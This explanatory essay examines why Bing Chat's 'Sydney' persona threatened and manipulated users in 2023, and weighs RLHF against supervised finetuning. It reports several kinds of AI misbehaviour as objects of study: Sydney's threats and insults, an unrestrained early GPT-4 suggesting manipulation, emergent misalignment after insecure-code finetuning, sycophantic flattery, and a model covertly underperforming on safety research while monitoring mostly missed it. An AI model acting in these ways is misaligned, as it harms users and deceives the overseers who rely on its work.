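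The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's team warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 "that hadn't been given more training", and said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead with the release.

This is good evidence for the hurry, since it comes from people who knew of the discussions and fits what happened next. The warning also suggests that Bing's model had not had all of its RLHF, because at OpenAI in early 2023, training meant to reduce bizarre answers would very likely have included RLHF. But the same warning could apply to a model that had a few weeks of RLHF and needed more, so Gwern's description of this as "further proof that it was the RLHF that was skipped" is too strong.

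Some details in the Journal's report fit Gwern's account less well. Most Microsoft employees had to treat OpenAI like any outside supplier, as Gwern had supposed, but a few teams had access to the models' code and weights. Microsoft was also already building OpenAI's technology into Bing when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not start the project, though it may have led Microsoft to rush it.

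OpenAI's staff have also described GPT-4 before its safety training. Dave Willner, the company's head of trust and safety, told the Atlantic in 2023 that the model "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror". If a user was considering self-harm, it could encourage them. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, recalled that it could suggest "crazy, manipulative things" when someone asked how to persuade a person to date them. Hundreds of human testers then rated its answers, and training on the ratings removed some of this behavior.

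The resemblance to Sydney is clear, and Microsoft had blamed Sydney's behavior on Bing's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Microsoft's old chatbot data is therefore not needed to explain Sydney's manipulation, because GPT-4 was capable of it from the start. The resemblance also makes it more likely that Sydney was close to the untreated model.

### The New Yorker's contrary account

The most direct evidence against Gwern's hypothesis is in Charles Duhigg's December 2023 New Yorker article. Microsoft's responsible AI division was among the company's first groups to receive GPT-4, and it had experts try to provoke bad answers. One of them asked the model to play a sexual predator grooming a twelve-year-old. The model did so alarmingly well, and Bird ordered new safeguards.

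Duhigg writes that Microsoft then finetuned the model, and he names RLHF as the method. Hundreds of workers around the world asked Microsoft's version of GPT-4 questions, including many borderline ones. For each question the model gave two slightly different answers side by side, and the worker chose the better one. The model learned from hundreds of thousands of such choices.

Gwern immediately acknowledged the conflict and conceded that Duhigg could not simply have mistaken some other technique for RLHF, because the article describes Microsoft's automated testing separately. Gwern offered two possible explanations. Either Duhigg's sources at Microsoft had confused the order of events, and the RLHF came after the Sydney scandal, or Gwern was wrong and Microsoft had done RLHF before the launch but "so incompetently that no one noticed".

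Gwern thought the first more likely, partly because Bing later acted much more like a model with RLHF. The article also showed Microsoft's preference for fixing problems after release. "You have to experiment in public," Kevin Scott told Duhigg. When colleagues disagreed over whether an image generator's pictures of empty shelves would upset people, Scott and Bird released a limited version and waited for complaints.

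At least some of the RLHF probably came before the launch, unless Duhigg's sources misled him or he misunderstood them. He presents the RLHF as a response to what the expert testers found, and Bird was already describing such findings at the launch. It would be odd for Microsoft to discover the problem in 2022 and wait until after February to start fixing it. A later date is still possible, and Parakhin's post shows that Bing was using RLHF by 1 March.

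Gwern's second possibility also need not involve incompetence. The training that Duhigg describes dealt with single questions on sensitive subjects, such as what to tell a twelve-year-old about condoms. Workers who compare answers to such questions teach a model caution about sex and weapons, but little about how to behave on the tenth turn of an argument over the date, or when a user changes the subject from love to rakes. Parakhin said that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that the team had only recently discovered the drift in longer ones. A model could have had a lot of this kind of RLHF and still have become Sydney. This is conjecture, but it reconciles Duhigg's article with the screenshots without anyone being wrong about the dates.

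### The trials in India

A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, well before the launch. Parakhin said that Sydney had run for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The first version used Turing-Megatron, a language model Microsoft had developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, and later versions were gradual improvements.

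He was wrong about the feedback. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India named Gupta had posted a complaint about the chatbot in November 2022. The chatbot had told Gupta that nobody would listen to a complaint, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and desperate.

Which model wrote this matters for Gwern's argument. If it was GPT-4, Sydney's character existed before ChatGPT came out, so the race that followed cannot have created it. If it was an older model, GPT-4 was not needed to produce a hostile Sydney. The cause would more likely be something the two systems shared, perhaps the finetuning data, as Gwern had speculated, or the instructions.

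In June 2024 the New York Times published an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. In the early version of the report carried by the NZ Herald, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the approval of the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that was supposed to review new models. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

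Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, initially denied Kokotajlo's allegations. He said that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a review. Microsoft confirmed the allegations after the article was published. Shaw said that, after more research, the company had found that Bing "did run a small flight", meaning a trial on a limited number of users.

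Some people in India were therefore using an early GPT-4 in 2022. Gupta may have been one of them, but the trial was small and other users presumably had older models. If Gupta did use GPT-4, OpenAI was only about two months into its six months of safety work at the time, so the model had probably undergone little of it. That would fit Gwern's hypothesis, but it would not show what Microsoft did to the model between November and February.

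The reversal also bears on the New Yorker's account. Microsoft's spokesman got a basic fact about the company's own use of GPT-4 wrong, and it took research to correct him. Ten months later, people at Microsoft could as easily have misremembered whether the RLHF came before or after the launch.

Microsoft says in a policy statement that the joint board's review process began in 2021, and it lists GPT-4 among the models that went through it. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's complaint, since the review could have followed the Indian trial. A jury heard the wider argument over OpenAI's caution in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. The Piedmont Exedra described her as one of three witnesses who suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. This argument and the dispute about the board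 both concern who approved what, and have little bearing on how Sydney was trained.

### The claims one by one

In the table, a claim is "confirmed" if Microsoft or OpenAI has stated it publicly, "supported" if most of the evidence favors it, "disputed" if there is substantial evidence on both sides, and "unknown" if there is too little evidence to judge.

| Claim | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
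| Bing's model was a GPT-4 | Confirmed | Mehdi's statement of 14 March 2023, in GeekWire |
| It lacked some of the safety training of the GPT-4 released in March | Supported | The handover in summer 2022; OpenAI's later six months of work; OpenAI's warning |
| It had no RLHF at all at launch | Disputed | For: repetition loops, Bird's silence. Against: Duhigg's article |
| It had finetuning before launch | Confirmed | Bird's talk, though "fine-tuning" may include RLHF |
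| The finetuning used dialogues from Microsoft's older chatbots | Unknown | Only Sydney's style suggests it |
| Microsoft released it in a hurry | Supported | The Wall Street Journal on OpenAI's advice to slow down |
| The hurry decided the choice of training method | Unknown | Gwern's reasoning about what an engineer would do |
| Search results fed Sydney's publicity back to it | Supported | Thompson's conversation about von Hagen |
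| OpenAI supplied a snapshot from partway through training | Unknown | "Early version" fits a finished base model at least as well |

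## What the episode shows about training methods

Shortly before Bing Chat's launch, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF for language models at OpenAI, defended that work in an essay on LessWrong. Some people who worry about AI risk thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up a dangerous race. Christiano answered that it had made little difference to profits so far, because training on good examples worked "nearly as well".

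Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. In his view, people were impressed because ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anyone could easily try, and because they hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become.

Sydney then seemed to provide a test. Habryka wrote that if Gwern's account was correct, Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. "Unviable" was too strong, since Microsoft kept Bing Chat open and began raising its turn limits within days. But Sydney clearly embarrassed Microsoft in a way that ChatGPT had not embarrassed OpenAI.

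Christiano had relied partly on comparisons between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised finetuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He considered the difference real but modest. Gwern objected that average scores on benign test questions are weak evidence of how a model will behave with hostile users.

Suppose one chatbot threatens a user in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and another in 1 out of a million. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no threats from the first chatbot, so the two will probably look equally safe. With a million conversations a day, the first makes about 100 threats a day and the second about one. Users who try to provoke threats increase the difference between these numbers, and may increase the ratio too.

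Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply finetuned the model badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot model LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. This weakens the best behavioral evidence for Gwern's hypothesis, because if good finetuning is enough to prevent repetition loops, Sydney's loops may show only that its finetuning was poor.

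Habryka found this plausible but was skeptical, and offered a bet. He expected failures "substantially more catastrophic" than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to solve the problem with more supervised training and no RLHF. Microsoft probably never tried this, because Bing was using RLHF by 1 March. The use of RLHF fits Habryka's prediction about the repair, but it doesn't show that better finetuning would have failed.

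Text-davinci-002 is also an imperfect example of a model without RLHF. OpenAI had finetuned it on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so human judgments shaped it without a reward model. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of the earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have acquired their good behavior by training on their outputs.

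### One case and many differences

Sydney and ChatGPT differed in at least six ways that could have affected their behavior.

| Difference | ChatGPT at its launch | Bing Chat at its launch | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3.5 | An early GPT-4 | A stronger model can sustain a character more convincingly |
| Example dialogues | OpenAI's own | Unknown | Poor examples can teach bad habits or leave gaps |
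| RLHF | Yes | Disputed | It can penalise hostility directly |
| Hidden instructions | Short | Long, with a secret name and confidential rules | They give the model something to defend |
| Live search | No | Yes | It can bring reports about Sydney into the prompt |
| Users | The general public | People from a waiting list, some hunting for the rules | They can steer conversations into unusual territory |

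Even if each of these had only two possible settings, there would be 64 combinations, and the two chatbots cover only two of them. The causes may also have worked together. A long argument might have caused trouble only in combination with the fault in tagging speakers that Parakhin described, and only in a model without thorough RLHF.

GPT-4's release in March 2023 provided some evidence against Hubinger's fear that a model of that size would remain hostile despite full RLHF. The version in ChatGPT came from the same family as Bing's model, and it did not become known for threatening people. The comparison does not show what made the difference, because OpenAI's version also had other safety training, different instructions and, at first, no live search.

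A proper experiment would start from one base model and change only the training. OpenAI had done something close to this with GPT-3. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared a version finetuned on written demonstrations with one that was then also trained with RLHF. Human judges generally preferred the RLHF version's answers. This supports Habryka's general view of RLHF, but the judges mostly rated answers to ordinary requests, so the study doesn't show how a model with finetuning alone behaves in a long quarrel.

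### Comparing the methods directly

Later researchers tested how each method copes with situations outside its training examples. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, worked with an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model that could read both text and images. (SFT is short for supervised finetuning.)

One task was a card game. The model saw four cards and had to use each card's number once in an equation that equalled 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule. The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model learned to give directions as compass points, such as "northeast", then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

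Chu and colleagues trained one copy with more finetuning and another with reinforcement learning, in which a program checked each answer and the model could try again. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of individual navigation steps correct under the unfamiliar rules.

| Task | Starting point | After finetuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text only | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
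| Card game, with images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The model had handled left and right fairly well before the extra training, so its collapse in navigation was more than a failure to learn the new rule. It had apparently learned to answer in compass points whatever the prompt asked for.

Sydney might have failed in a similar way if its finetuning taught it how to answer search questions but little about what to do when users challenged its answers. But a program can check whether an equation equals 24, whereas RLHF depends on an imperfect model of what people like. Chu and colleagues also found that the model needed some finetuning before reinforcement learning, to make its output consistent enough to score.

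Their title overstates the case against finetuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) revisited the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle, and found that much of the failure came from training on instructions that never varied. Varying the instructions during training made finetuned models much better at handling new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning.

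Finetuning can also outperform reinforcement learning when the examples come from a stronger model, a technique called distillation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that this can happen with reasoning in relatively small models, though it accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better and tries to close the gap by filtering the finetuning data.

In its January 2025 report on its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model, which then solved 47.0% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. A second copy of the base model, finetuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, solved 72.6%. But R1 had itself learned through reinforcement learning, so the second copy partly inherited the benefits of that method.

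These results favour a position between Habryka's and Christiano's. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the examples are narrow, but good examples can remove much of that advantage. Such examples are hard to get for a company without a well-behaved model to copy or the time to collect varied dialogues. Microsoft may have been in this situation in 2022, though nobody outside the companies knows what examples it had. None of these experiments measured threats or declarations of love.

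### Later failures with other causes

Finetuning can introduce bad behavior as well as leave gaps. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through RLHF, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. The finetuned model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

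In control experiments, finetuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did finetuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly sabotage its user's code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Gwern suspected that supervised finetuning would mostly undo earlier RLHF. The main result shows that it can undo a good deal, but the controls show that it doesn't always. Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that even harmless finetuning data made chat models somewhat more willing to answer dangerous requests, though harmful data had a much larger effect. If OpenAI had given Microsoft a model with RLHF, the effect of Microsoft's finetuning would have depended heavily on the dialogues it used.

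Reinforcement learning has produced failures of its own. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive plans. OpenAI first said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account in May, it said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

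Average ratings looked good both for Sydney, which quarrelled with its users, and for this version of GPT-4o, which agreed with them too readily. Bing's testers approved of most of Sydney's answers in the week of the worst screenshots. OpenAI's tests with small groups of users also went well, although some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Gwern's warning about averages therefore applies even more strongly to RLHF, because RLHF makes the ratings the target of training.

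OpenAI reported a more recent failure that was harder to see in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (4 November 2026). It found that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did poor work on safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making AI more capable. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company's monitoring mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks but did not find the exact cause, so reinforcement learning is only a possible one.

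RLHF is well suited to removing faults that raters can immediately recognize and mark down, such as threats, but much less suited to removing faults that they enjoy or cannot detect. One commenter on Gwern's hypothesis took comfort that Sydney was at least no evidence against RLHF in larger models. Someone replied that users' tricks for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions had already shown RLHF's weaknesses.

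### Did the threats mean anything?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Hubinger's use of the word "misaligned" for Sydney. He argued that a language model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without doing so, just as it can invent a book title without having seen such a book. He thought better evidence of misalignment would be text that led to someone's death, or was at least optimised for that purpose.

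Hubinger replied that he had instead chosen examples in which the chatbot did not do what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. Wentworth fully accepted that standard but doubted that Hubinger had used it to choose the examples. He thought an invented fact that a user believed and later sued over would be worse for Microsoft than an insult. Hubinger's argument is stronger here, because ChatGPT also invented facts, whereas threats were a new problem that Microsoft could hardly have wanted.

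Other commenters questioned how far a model's words can be separated from its aims. One imagined a future model that could send requests over the internet and had just written that it was thinking of ways to kill somebody. That sentence would now be part of the model's input, so its next actions would depend partly on it. Another pointed to systems that turned a language model's written plans into a robot's movements, where a threat could become an instruction. This concern has become more practical since 2023 because companies now routinely let language models run programs and use other software.

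One commenter proposed a test of Bing's aims. The user would say that reading a certain actor's name would make them harm themselves, then provoke the chatbot by talking about ways of hacking it. If Bing used the name only after the provocation, this would suggest that it intended to hurt the user. Somebody tried this about five times. Bing sounded annoyed and ended the conversation in most cases, but it never wrote the name. This mildly supports Wentworth, although five conversations are very few and Bing had little opportunity to write the name because it often ended them.

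The dispute over Sydney's aims has little effect on the comparison of training methods, because RLHF penalises a threatening reply whether or not there is a plan behind it. But if there were a plan, a model that had only stopped writing threats might be no safer, and would be harder to assess.

### Sydney in later models

In February 2023, Gwern also predicted that articles, posts and screenshots about Sydney would end up in the training data of future models, which would then learn the character. Microsoft could change Bing and remove every mention of Sydney from its own data, but it couldn't remove them from everybody else's. Unlike the loop through live search, this effect would occur without the model looking anything up.

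In 2024 Gwern reported that Sydney-like characters had appeared in other systems, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. The most striking samples came from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released that July. Gwern was not surprised, since Meta had collected a great deal of web text and the base model had no assistant training to hide the character. Gwern expected the character to be even stronger in Llama 4, which would also learn from images, because much of the original Sydney text existed only as screenshots.

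The Llama samples make it very likely that the model had learned about Sydney, but they do not show that reading about Sydney made Llama more hostile to people who had never mentioned Sydney. A large base model can imitate any well-known character when the prompt suggests one. The reports about Claude and Copilot are even harder to interpret, because a model can threaten someone without having learned it from Sydney. Gwern foresaw part of this difficulty and expected people to dismiss weak appearances of Sydney in commercial models as products of the prompt.

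*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the broader idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving badly or well. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to act as an assistant reduced these differences but did not remove them.

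The experiment makes Gwern's prediction more credible, since stories about AI can evidently influence a model that learns from them. It doesn't measure Sydney's own influence. The researchers added large numbers of documents on one theme, while text about Sydney is a tiny part of the web, which also contains decades of science fiction about murderous computers.
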